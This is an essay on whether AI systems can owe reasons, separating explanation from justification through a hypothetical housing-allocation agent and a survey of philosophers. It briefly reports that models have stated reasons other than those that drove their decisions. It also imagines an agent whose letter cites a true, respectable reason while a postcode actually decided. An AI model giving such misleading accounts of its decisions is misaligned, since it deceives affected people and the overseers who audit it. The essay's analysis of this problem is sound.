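# Can an AI system owe reasons, and should reason-giving be a training target?

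## What is the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it?

People who lose out from a decision can often demand to know why, and somebody has a duty to tell them. Institutions now leave a growing share of such decisions to AI systems, which can also write the letter giving the reasons. Could an AI system itself owe those reasons? And should developers train systems to act in ways that they can justify to the people affected? Both questions depend on what we mean by "giving reasons", which covers two different activities, explaining and justifying.

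In a hypothetical case, a city housing office has a few emergency flats and far more applicants. It lets an AI agent, a program that can read the files and act on them without waiting for a clerk, choose who gets the next flat. Mira applies after her landlord evicts her, but the agent gives the flat to someone else. She receives a letter that lists one reason: her documents were incomplete. The last page of her eviction notice, which had the date on it, was missing.

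Explaining a refusal means identifying what caused it, whether or not it was right. Justifying it means giving reasons that show it was right, or at least permissible. "Your documents were incomplete" could be either an explanation or a justification. Much of the confusion between the two comes from English using "because" for both.

Philosophers draw the same distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor could introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The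 reduction in child obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it wouldn't be her reason for introducing it.

A normative reason can also be outweighed. The missing page counts in favour of refusing Mira, since the office cannot tell whether she loses her home tonight or in three months, but two small children and a hard frost might count for more. To justify the refusal, someone has to show that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it.

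A motivating reason does not have to be true either. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. The supposed infidelity motivates him, but his belief in it explains the killing, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explanatory reasons from motivating ones. In the housing case, Mira uploads every page, the software drops one, and the agent refuses her for submitting incomplete documents. The dropped page explains the refusal, but "your documents were incomplete" is false, so it cannot count in favour of refusing her.

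People dispute whether a machine ever acts in light of any consideration. For now, "moved the system" can mean just that the consideration made the difference. If the page had been in place and everything else had been the same, the agent would have given Mira the flat.

The agent in the case runs on a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Many such models write out intermediate working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make highly rated attempts more likely. The training target is the property that the scores reward, or that worked examples demonstrate. The choice of target matters a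 lot to Mira. If the office's supplier rewards letters that applicants accept without complaint, the model will get better at writing acceptable letters, but nothing in the process will tie a letter to whatever settled the ranking. Experiments have found models stating reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions.

### Two questions about one letter

The reason given in a refusal letter explains the decision if it led the system to refuse, and justifies the decision if it is a good reason for refusing the person. A stated reason can do both, either one alone, or neither.

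| | Good reason for refusing Mira | Bad reason for refusing Mira |
|---|---|---|
| **It moved the system** | The letter cites the missing page, and the missing page decided the matter | The letter cites her postcode, and her postcode decided the matter |
| **It did not move the system** | The letter cites the missing page, but her postcode decided the matter | The letter cites a form that the office abolished last year, but her postcode decided the matter |

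If the office turned Mira away because of the missing page, and it turns away everyone whose notice lacks a date, the same sentence gives her both the explanation and the justification. She also knows that she needs to find the page.

The letter that cites Mira's postcode fully explains the decision but doesn't justify it, because where she used to live has no bearing on how badly she needs housing. A postcode can also be a proxy for information that nobody entered in the file. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that seemingly neutral data can carry race or gender into a credit score. The letter is still useful to Mira because it gives her grounds for a complaint.

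A good reason that played no part in the decision is much more awkward. The page is missing, and a missing page is a fair ground for refusal, but the agent had already put Mira at the bottom of the list because of her postcode. Every word of the letter is true, so a supervisor who reads it will find nothing wrong. Then Mira finds the page and applies again, and the agent refuses her again and gives some other respectable reason.

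The letter about the abolished form fails on both counts, and for that very reason it does less harm than it might. A visibly bad reason invites a challenge, and the challenge may bring the postcode to light. (A letter can also pass both tests and still leave Mira without an answer, if nobody who owes her one stands behind it.)

### The case for justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people subject to automated decisions should want justifications and give up on explanations. On their view, explaining a decision means giving the reason that motivated it, which nobody can do for large, opaque models. Popular explanation tools build a substitute model instead. Suppose a complex model denies a loan to an applicant called Steve. LIME, one of these tools, constructs a much simpler linear model that also denies him the loan, and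 the weights of this simple model serve as the explanation. But the simple model approximates the complex one only near Steve's case, so another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights from the same complex model. Steve therefore receives a rationalisation made up after the fact.

Justifying a decision requires less than explaining it, because a justification needs only normative reasons. These are facts about the applicants rather than about the model's inner workings, so people can weigh them by standards open to public debate even when the model is opaque.

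Babic and colleagues rely on an analogy with appeal courts. An appeal judge reads the trial judge's opinion and assesses whether the stated reasons hold up, without investigating what really drove the decision, such as a former prosecutor's sympathy for the police. Similarly, people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulation, even though nobody fully understands how it works. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model that is both reliable and justifiable deserves trust on the same terms, even if no one can explain it.

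They think choosing between competing values is a human job, at least at present, so they do not expect the machine to write the justification. People supply the normative reasons, and the system only has to make decisions that those reasons can support. In Mira's office, officials would decide whether a missing page is a fair ground for refusal in an emergency, rather than having the agent draft a letter on its own behalf.

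Babic and colleagues' argument is strong against tools like LIME. Its positive half depends on causes more than its conclusion allows, and its own examples are the best evidence of this. In one, an algorithm ranks a hundred patients waiting for kidneys. The first fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the last fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, but they consider the possibility that a random process like a coin toss may have settled every position. They doubt that a lottery suits kidneys in ordinary times, though it might suit scarce vaccines in an emergency. But a lottery can justify Tom's place only if it actually took place. Any justification that appeals to a fair procedure therefore contains a claim about what produced the decision.

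The appeal court has the same exception, which they concede in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter, however well the opinion reads. The postcode hidden by the letter is like that bribe. They also describe a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not bring trust in it. They are right, but here understanding takes away trust that the patients should never have had, and a patient who knows nothing about the cars will go on trusting the algorithm.

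### Does a good justification make transparency unnecessary?

Some philosophers go further and hold that every reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifiability. They imagine one model that makes a recommendation, a second that writes an argument for it, and an official who reads the argument and decides. They then go through the usual reasons for wanting transparency.

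People who want to plan ahead, for instance, can do so more easily around reasonable standards than around a model's quirks. Mira can find a page more easily than she can change where she used to live. When people contest a decision, it should be overturned if it fails the right standard, and how the model reached it doesn't settle whether it does. Arguments also help people know what to trust, because an argument for a wrong decision has to contain a false fact or a bad inference, which the official has a chance to catch. Models mostly work from proxies, so someone who learns the true cause of a decision learns which proxy counted but may still not know whether the decision was right.

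Górski gives the example of a feature-importance tool, which might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection of a loan. The applicant can do very little with that information. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (how the result stands up to scrutiny). He complains that explainable AI serves discovery, when consumers need justification. He would still keep the technical explanation and add a legal justification to it.

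The hard test for the stronger claim is a refusal whose good justification hides a bad cause. Over a year, the agent might refuse applicants from Mira's district when one page is missing, and everyone else only when three are missing. Each refusal letter cites pages that really are missing, and either standard would be reasonable if the agent applied it to everybody, so no one could detect the unequal treatment from a single letter.

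Defenders of the claim agree that cases like this one are unfair. They propose auditing the stated reasons side by side, which will reveal the inconsistency without anyone having to look inside the model.

They are right that nobody needs the network's internal numbers, but the auditor still found an explanation in the ordinary sense when she sorted the letters by district, saw two standards, and concluded that the postcode made the difference. She had to suspect postcodes before she thought to sort by them. A quicker test, and one that checks causation directly, would be to put a different postcode into Mira's file, run the agent fifty times on each version, and compare the results. Even this can miss a proxy, such as a school whose name reveals the district. So they have a good case against requiring access to the inner workings, but not against requiring explanation in general. The test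 also gives some reason to doubt that motivating reasons are out of reach. LIME may not reveal them, but an office can often find out whether a postcode changed an outcome.

The defence also depends on the official. If a person reads every argument and applies the same standard to each, the procedure is arguably fair even if the model she uses has oddities. Nobody does this in Mira's office. The agent makes the decisions there, so the procedure is whatever causes its choices.

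There may be a wrong here that no later justification repairs. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) attributes it to a breach of duties of consideration, which decision-makers owe to the people they decide about and can violate by using an opaque system. If the postcode settled Mira's place, her papers were never considered, and finding a sound reason for the decision afterwards does not change that.

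A justification bears on whether the office treated Mira rightly. To predict how the agent will treat a later applicant from the same district with a perfect file, the office needs to know what caused the agent's decision about Mira.

### What people subject to decisions ask for

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that people affected by a decision read purposes into even a simple scoring system and see the intentions of the institution behind it. These people therefore, they say, ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about, but explainable AI has mostly addressed how. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier studies and includes no survey of its own. In one of those studies, members of a local community helped choose the priorities of a system for distributing donated food, such as food access,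 income and travel time. The participants became more willing to accept decisions, even those that sent a donation elsewhere.

Acceptance is an unreliable measure, since an office could raise it with a well-written letter. Kolářová and Schmude warn that, without explanations to ground them, people can adjust justifications until they satisfy the reader, even while the system discriminates. By justification they mean the norms and values that guide a system's use, laid out so that people can dispute them, as distinct from text that merely rationalises a single output. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. One sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles that the institution gave for the system.

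They conclude that people need both: the institution states the goals and rules of its decisions, and it keeps records that show whether the system followed them. In Mira's case, the office would publish its order of priority for emergency flats and keep a record that shows whether her postcode affected her place in the queue. If the record and the rules disagree, the office has to account for the difference.

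## What does it take to owe someone reasons?

When the housing office's records and rules disagree, somebody has to answer to Mira for it. Suppose a human clerk called Daniel refuses her application. Mira can properly demand a justification from Daniel but not from his filing cabinet, and philosophers disagree about why. Some explain this by how Daniel makes decisions, others by Mira's standing to question him, the words in his letter, or the institution that employs him.

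### Answering for one's judgments

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that being morally responsible for something just means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. The demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's evaluative judgments, meaning her view of what counts in favour of what. We can sensibly ask Daniel to justify refusing Mira, because he treated something about her as a reason to refuse. But "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not a justification, because his height doesn't reflect his judgments.

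These judgments need not be conscious. Suppose Daniel sincerely believes that applicants from every district deserve equal treatment, but feels some distrust when he reads Mira's postcode. Smith discusses a similar person, who holds egalitarian views but still finds herself taking someone's race as a reason not to hire them. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to demand justification from this person, because people's stated beliefs do not determine what they treat as a reason. Daniel does not have to remember his reasons, either. It is enough that he had some and that others can reasonably expect him to defend them. His defense may succeed, because he can be answerable for the refusal even if it was not wrong.

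*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the David Shoemaker article that Smith was answering and from which she took her title, divides responsibility into three kinds. An action or attitude is attributable to a person when it expresses what she is like, so that others can fairly call her generous or cowardly because of it. She is answerable for it when others can ask for and assess the reasons she thought justified it. She is accountable for it when others may sanction her, if only by showing resentment, because she has flouted a demand that defines her relationship with them.

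Shoemaker and Smith disagree about the mother of a serial killer who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker thinks the caring is attributable to her because it reveals something deep about her. But he thinks it rests on no judgment she could defend, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. Smith doubts that the caring is so groundless. A mother who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it, so it seems to respond to a shared history. People who have to defend their love for someone do point to such things.

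She admits that examples like this cannot settle the question, because neither side can prove what the caring rests on. Psychological research has not settled it either. Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and make up the justification afterwards. This seems to favour Shoemaker, but Smith replies that a quick intuition may itself embody a judgment.

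Smith's better argument concerns when people withdraw criticism. Someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting Bill in hospital after a terrible accident, then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and withdraws the charge. The disorder largely explains Joe's conduct, so by Shoemaker's definition of attributability the criticism should still apply. Smith thinks people withdraw it because they no longer see Joe as answerable. She makes a good case that a trait can explain what someone does without being his responsibility, but the example does not prove that the mother's love contains a judgment. She also concedes that the disorder is a problem for her own view, since the sufferer's fears seem to reflect judgments too, though mistaken ones.

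The disagreement extends to sanctions. In one of Shoemaker's stories, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary. She drops increasingly heavy hints, then gives up on him in disappointment. In another, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way for both, though the affairs are more serious. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so her outburst could not have given him a new kind of responsibility.

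If Smith is right, Daniel owes Mira a justification for anything in his conduct that she can morally criticise. If Shoemaker is right, she might fairly think him callous because of an attitude he has no reasons for, and he would not owe her a justification for it.

Shoemaker later tightened the requirements. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, which has the same title, answerability requires being able to say why one did something instead of not doing it. Daniel must therefore be able to see the facts in Mira's favour as reasons, even if he finds them too weak. Accountability requires empathy, which can mean either feeling what others feel or seeing that their concerns might give one reasons. People can have one capacity without the other. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities judge moral questions poorly but can feel what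 they have done to someone, so on this view they are accountable but not answerable. Psychopaths largely fail to see other people's interests as reasons, so Shoemaker thinks that others can despise them for their cruelty but cannot properly call them to account for it. Dana Nelkin, whose argument Talbert sets out elsewhere, disputes even the charge of cruelty, because she holds that someone who cannot recognise moral considerations cannot show the kind of disregard that cruelty involves.

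### What a demand presupposes

A passer-by might think Daniel's refusal is unjust, but Mira seems to have a claim on him that the passer-by lacks. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Stephen Darwall (2007) explains such claims by imagining that someone is standing on your foot.

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, perhaps just by whimpering. If he sympathises, he will regard your pain as a bad thing that anyone well placed to stop it, including him, has reason to stop. Or you could demand that he move. The demand gives him a reason that concerns what he is doing to you, and he can accept that reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason because it depends on one person being able to address a valid claim to another.

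In an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall listed what such a demand presupposes. The speaker has the authority to make it, it gives the other person a reason he would not otherwise have had, and that person is answerable to the speaker. Darwall defines these ideas in terms of one another. To show what they add to an ordinary rule, he imagines a man who carefully avoids treading on feet because he accepts a supreme rule against it, but who denies that anyone may demand this of him. The man follows the rule perfectly, but if he ever did tread on someone's foot, he would see no reason to answer to the person he had hurt.

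Making a demand of someone also assumes something about that person. For Darwall, holding a person responsible commits you to thinking that he can recognise your authority, comply because of it, and hold himself responsible if he fails. Darwall calls this second-personal competence. Someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion temporarily lacks it, so, as Darwall told Dall'Agnol, nobody can intelligibly hold that person responsible. By contrast, you can advise a friend to take her medicine without supposing that she could ever see why it is good for her, because it is enough that she trusts you.

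Competence matters even in a steep hierarchy. A sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and warns him that she can put him in detention if he disobeys. She has to assume that her warning differs from the same threat made by someone with no right to carry it out. It can differ only if the private is able to accept her authority and hold himself to the order, rather than merely give in to force.

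On Darwall's account, Mira's complaint assumes that she has the authority to insist on a fair decision and that Daniel can recognise that authority. If her claim to a fair decision is valid, he is answerable to her when she says he has ignored it, and so he owes her reasons. Darwall also holds that usefulness cannot establish this kind of authority, so nobody gains the right to demand things of Daniel just because treating him as responsible would make him more careful.

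### The right to a justification

Rainer Forst (2017), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, starts with the person who is owed reasons. He argues that everyone has a moral right to justification, which means that nobody may subject another person to actions or rules that they could not justify to her as an equal. Others have a matching duty to justify what they do to her, and neither the right nor the duty is more basic. The idea comes from Kant, who said that a false promise treats its victim as a mere means because she cannot possibly agree to what the liar is doing.

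A justification of this kind must meet two criteria, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity forbids people from making demands that they deny to others, or imposing their own interests and values on people who have no reason to share them. If Daniel once lost a page of his own tax return and expected a week to find it, he cannot refuse Mira a week. Generality requires that everyone a rule is supposed to bind has an equal part in justifying it. This test resembles Thomas Scanlon's, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Like Jürgen Habermas, Forst also wants the people concerned to take part in actual discussion. He applies the strict version of the test to moral norms and basic rights. An ordinary rule about housing documents only has to result from a proper democratic process, so Mira could not cancel it just by objecting.

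Forst sets almost no conditions on who can be owed reasons. A person needs no "driver's licence" in justification. Small children have the right to justification, and so do people who have lost their powers of reasoning, and others must treat them on the basis of reasons that fit their interests and needs. Darwall similarly says, in the interview with Dall'Agnol, that trustees might claim rights on behalf of a being that cannot claim them for itself.

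The person who owes the reasons needs more than the ability to produce them. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, Forst (2014) replies to critics that practical reason includes knowing that one has to justify oneself, as well as knowing how to do it. A clerk who could produce a respectable argument for any decision, but never saw that he owed anyone an argument, would know only how to justify himself.

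### Standing by one's words

Daniel's letter creates obligations of its own. The American philosopher Robert Brandom explained such obligations in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to whatever follows from the claim, and takes responsibility for showing that he is entitled to it if someone challenges him. Other people may then rely on the claim, repeat it, and refer anyone who doubts it back to the speaker.

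Speakers can make many claims without proving them first, but if someone gives a reason for doubting a claim, the speaker must defend it or withdraw it. Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each participant tracks which claims the others are committed to and which they are entitled to. A speaker who repeatedly fails to defend or withdraw challenged claims loses credibility, like the boy who cried wolf, until nobody treats what he says as a claim they can rely on.

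A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" in front of red things makes no commitment by saying it. It may report colours very reliably, but it cannot infer that the thing is coloured or see that calling it green would be a mistake.

Suppose Daniel writes that he refused Mira because of the missing page, when in fact her postcode made him distrust her. On Smith's account, he is answerable for that distrust. Brandom's account also holds him to the reason he wrote, whatever his motive. If Mira returns with the page, Daniel cannot refuse her again on a ground that was already in the file unless he retracts his stated reason. She can press him on this without knowing his motives, because his commitment comes from what he wrote.

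### Answering to a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how different disciplines understand accountability, describes a severe version in ancient Athens. Elected officials there had to justify themselves to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who lost could be tried, and then exiled or executed.

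Cranefield and Oren divide the process into phases, following a later scholar, Schillemans. The actor first gives information about its conduct. The forum then asks for more and the actor defends itself. Finally, the forum reaches a verdict and decides whether to impose a sanction. An office that publishes an annual report nobody may question has completed only the information phase. Another scholar, Lindberg, requires the forum to have the right both to ask for a justification and to sanction an actor who fails to provide one. Punishment is only one possible result. People whom a public service has failed usually want a remedy, which for Mira might be a flat, some money, or a change in procedure that protects the next applicant.

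Bovens's definition doesn't require the actor to have any particular mental state. The council can summon a housing department even though the department feels no guilt. He thinks public accountability is valuable because it gives citizens democratic control, prevents concentrations of power, and makes administrations learn from their mistakes. According to Darwall, benefits like these cannot by themselves give anyone authority over anyone else. The two views can be reconciled if a statute gives the auditor her authority and the benefits are reasons for passing the statute. But the department could then be fully accountable to the auditor and still owe Mira nothing, if the law gave Mira no right to ask for its reasons.

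### Five conditions for owing reasons

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions Daniel might have to meet to owe Mira reasons. He acted on reasons. He can understand that Mira is demanding a justification and that she is entitled to it. He can revise his judgment, or at least his decision, in response to what she says. He is committed afterwards to what he has said. Others may blame or sanction him if he has no good answer.

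| | Acts on reasons | Grasps the demand | Can revise | Bound by own words | Open to blame or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Required | Implied, since others must be able to expect a defence | Implied, since criticism calls on him to reconsider | Not required | Moral criticism, if he did wrong |
| Shoemaker, on answerability | Required, with a grasp of the opposing reasons | Required | Implied by his examples | Not required | Sanctions belong to accountability |
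| Darwall | Required | Required | Required: he can comply because the demand is valid | Not required | Required, including self-blame |
| Forst | Required | Required of a fully reasonable person | Implied | In part, through reciprocity | Not required |
| Brandom | Required, in drawing and defending inferences | Required | Required: he can withdraw a claim | Required | Loss of credibility |
| Bovens | Not required | Enough to answer the forum | Not required, though learning is a purpose | Not required | Required |

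The accounts differ most over sanctions. Smith separates the question of whether someone owes reasons from how severe the response to a failure should be. Severity depends on how serious the failure was, on the critic's relationship with the person and perhaps on the critic's own moral standing. Daniel could therefore owe Mira reasons even if she had no power over him. On Bovens's definition, if Daniel could withhold an explanation without consequence, giving it would be a courtesy and not something he owed. For Darwall, a sanction holds someone responsible only if that person could reasonably be expected to accept it as legitimate, so a penalty that merely hurts does not qualify.

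Revision determines whether Mira gains anything by arguing, though it looks like a minor condition beside acting on reasons. If Daniel could state his reasons perfectly but nothing she said could change his mind or his decision, she would learn only how he thinks. Her objections could make a difference only if she took them to an outside body with the power to overturn the refusal.

### Can someone owe reasons they cannot give?

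Shoemaker thinks not. In a passage quoted in *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013), he argues that a demand for justification presupposes that the person, as he is, can offer reasons. Shoemaker exempts the mother because a demand is a form of communication, and it has no point if the other person lacks the resources to respond.

Hubbs answers that people ask "Why?" for more than one purpose. Often they want information, and then the question is indeed pointless if there is none to give. But they may also be calling on someone to defend or disavow what he did. Hubbs draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, who noticed that the question can be fair even when the person has no answer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has no justification by his own standards, yet he accepts that he stole and that the question applies to him. Someone who took the thing believing it was hers would reject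 the question. So would a man who pumps poisoned water into a house without knowing it is poisoned, although others might ask him to justify his ignorance.

The thief cannot undo the theft, but Hubbs thinks he can answer for it by no longer claiming that it was legitimate. The mother can do much the same by admitting that her son does not deserve her care, while still caring for him. A puppy that has wrecked a couch can't answer for it in either way.

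Hubbs argues convincingly that a person can be answerable without having an answer. He still relies on a more modest capacity, because the thief and the mother both understand the question and can admit that they have no answer. What a person owes also changes. If Daniel realises that only the postcode put him off, he has no justification to give Mira, but he can tell her so and decide again.

Losing the ability to answer differs from never having had it. If Daniel has a stroke the day after he refuses her and can no longer speak, he still had reasons when he refused, so he is arguably still answerable in Smith's sense, even though nobody could decently press him. Talbert makes a related point about anger. People blame the dead, and they blame a committed Mafioso who will probably never see what he did wrong, without expecting either to understand. Blame evidently doesn't need a reply, but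 it is harder to say the same of a demand for reasons, which is a request for a reply.

Forst gives incapacity the least weight. On his view, someone who lacks the capacity to justify himself can still act, deliberate and communicate, but he "violates the norms valid in moral contexts". Other people may have to stop arguing with him and try to explain what is wrong with him, but the moral duties still hold. This protects Mira, whose right to a justification should not depend on which clerk she gets. It is less clear what it means for a clerk to have a duty he could never recognise.

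Somebody else would have to answer in Daniel's place. His manager might owe Mira reasons for having put him in charge of the files. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of responsibility called strict moral answerability to people who delegate, and under it the manager would owe those reasons even if she had done nothing wrong. The manager could work out from the file and the rules whether the refusal was right, but she could only guess at what had led Daniel to refuse.

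## Can an AI system owe reasons itself, or only the people behind it?

If the AI agent, rather than Daniel, refuses Mira, she is worse off in one respect. Daniel's manager could have sent her back to Daniel, who owed her reasons, but can only send her back to the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent could ever owe her reasons. Some of them think this matters less than it seems, because many people already owe her reasons.

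### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from Brandom's view that a speaker who makes a claim takes on responsibility for defending it.

1. Asserting something is an action, and whoever does it must answer for it.
2. Machines cannot answer for their actions.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.
4. Words that nobody has asserted do not, in themselves, give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.
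5. So a machine's output gives people reasons only when a person takes responsibility for it.

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. Sparrow and Flenady think there is also a testimony gap, because when a machine produces output, nobody has said anything unless a human being vouches for the machine.

They support the first premise with one of Brandom's examples. A two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to doing, so nobody treats the announcement as a real report.

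Sparrow and Flenady rely on near-agreement among philosophers for the second premise, and they say it makes no difference why the reader accepts it. Their own explanation is that people can hold something responsible only if they can conceive of it feeling remorse and of punishing it. But people distinguish remorse from mere irritation by facial expression and tone of voice. If something that looked like a filing cabinet appeared to be sorry, people would have no way to tell whether it was. Sparrow and Flenady concede that this explanation is controversial, and their main argument doesn't depend on it. The housing department is a difficulty for the explanation, because Mira can demand reasons from the department even though only its staff have faces.

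A bigger difficulty is that "answering for an action" covers several abilities, and the two premises may not be about the same one. The philosophers whom Sparrow and Flenady quote mostly deny that machines are full moral agents, the kind of thing that deserves blame. Brandom's speaker needs to be able to defend a claim or withdraw it, and stands to lose credibility. A machine might manage that without deserving blame. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that criticism of what people claim is already moral criticism, since a professional who makes an egregious error can face formal punishment. But on Smith's account, whether someone owes reasons is separate from how severely others may respond, so a machine that nobody could punish might still owe them. The condition that does count against machines is understanding the demand for reasons. An office can stop trusting an agent that keeps giving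 bad reasons, just as it can stop trusting a thermometer, and the two cases differ only if the agent can recognise that it is being challenged.

The fourth premise is too strong. Brandom allows that a listener can learn even from his parrot, if it is reliable, and Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person may watch a machine over time and form beliefs from its output on her own responsibility. Some reasons don't depend on anyone's word. If the agent writes that a page is missing, Mira can open the file and look. The missing page counts against her application whoever points it out. But she cannot look up whether the agent refused her because of that page, or whether it will raise a new objection once she supplies the page. For those she needs someone's word, so the testimony gap is a real problem for her there.

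Vouching can only partly fill the gap. If someone disputes the output, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who relied on it, but it doesn't justify what she said. She needs reasons for trusting the machine, though not a complete account of how it works. A long record of watching it get things right may be enough if her peers respect her judgment. The problem is worse when an institution holds people responsible for outputs they never vouched for and could not check, such as a clerk whose name the software prints on every refusal letter.

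### Do language models assert anything?

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about current models without relying on responsibility. He uses "assertion" narrowly, to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word.

1. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for their listeners: they give the listener's purpose in the conversation its proper weight, and speak accordingly.
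2. Present-day language models cannot have this respect.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best cases of assertion do.
5. Only something that can speak cooperatively is able to do that.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert anything.

Almotahari spends most of the argument on the second premise, starting from the claim that respect of this kind creates a debt. If two people are trying to find something out together and one takes the other's aims seriously, the other must do the same or become a freeloader. Someone who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it respect in return,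 so the chatbot must not have any.

He suggests that models lack a vulnerability people have to disrespect, which can make a person feel small or threaten how she sees herself. If developers built a model with this vulnerability, he says, the same reasoning would support the claim that it can cooperate.

The inference from "we owe an AI system nothing" to "it has no respect for us" is doubtful, as one of Almotahari's own exceptions shows. An adult can respect a toddler's purposes in a conversation without the toddler owing anything in return, because the adult makes most of the effort. Almotahari sets such exchanges aside as not fully cooperative, but a person asking a well-informed AI system for help might be in the same kind of exchange.

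He also has more direct evidence. Models state falsehoods, and researchers he quotes trace this to training that rewards plausible continuations of a text whether or not they are true. That describes the first stage of training, but developers can also reward correct answers, so they could try to build, and then measure, a disposition to get things right for the listener.

Almotahari's argument bears on Mira's case mainly through the condition that speakers are bound by their own words. If he is right, the agent cannot give her its word that the missing page was the only problem. His test of vulnerability is less relevant to owing reasons, because a company can owe a customer a refund or an explanation even though no insult could make it feel small.

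### Playing the game of reasons

Brandom's theory also offers a case for admitting machines to the "space of reasons", Wilfrid Sellars's name for the web of claims that people justify to one another. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses the theory to criticise recent accounts of whether AI systems can enter that space.

1. Any AI system able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons can belong in this space.
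2. The extreme complexity of a neural network does not stop a system built on it from being a rational agent.
3. So an AI system that can play the game belongs there, however complex its workings are.

Marchettoni thinks this reopens the debate about whether algorithms must be transparent. The second premise is reasonable, since nobody can learn Daniel's reasons by examining his neurons either. The first premise depends on what counts as playing. Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that language models only simulate assertion, however sophisticated their behaviour. A real player has commitments that others can hold it to, and Sambrotta thinks current models have none.

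For Brandom, commitments depend partly on other people. Someone who considers himself a good chess player has that standing only if players whose judgment he respects agree. If commitments work the same way, people can't tell whether an agent has any just by examining it, because the answer depends partly on how they treat it. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* applies this idea to training and argues that models can learn to follow the rules of inference only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce. Parents do something similar when they ask a small child for reasons before the child can give good ones.

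Recognition isn't enough, though. The agent also has to respond to challenges, and its responses have to affect its decisions as well as its words. Suppose Mira proves that the software dropped a page she had uploaded. If the agent agrees and apologises but leaves her place in the queue unchanged, it has withdrawn its claim in words while still acting on it.

In a related footnote, Sparrow and Flenady observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and cannot also be green, but it cannot stop at a red light. That objection applies to a chatbot that only talks. An agent that allocates flats can act on what it says, so the question is whether its allocations follow what it says.

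### The parallel with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List argues that anyone who accepts that corporations can be responsible has already accepted that something other than a human being can be.

1. People can properly hold something responsible if it can judge its choices morally and act on those judgments, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses.
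2. Some companies meet these conditions.
3. Electronic hardware is no barrier in principle to meeting them.
4. So people could properly hold some AI systems responsible.

One of List's cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible would have closed this gap in responsibility. List does not think this is enough to show that the company was responsible, because a hurricane can leave the same gap and nobody blames the hurricane.

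Whether something can owe reasons depends on whether it has the right abilities. A company with an ethics committee and working procedures can be "conversable", a term List takes from Philip Pettit, meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and it can respond with its own. Conversability covers much of what Mira wants from the agent, including the ability to grasp a demand and revise a decision.

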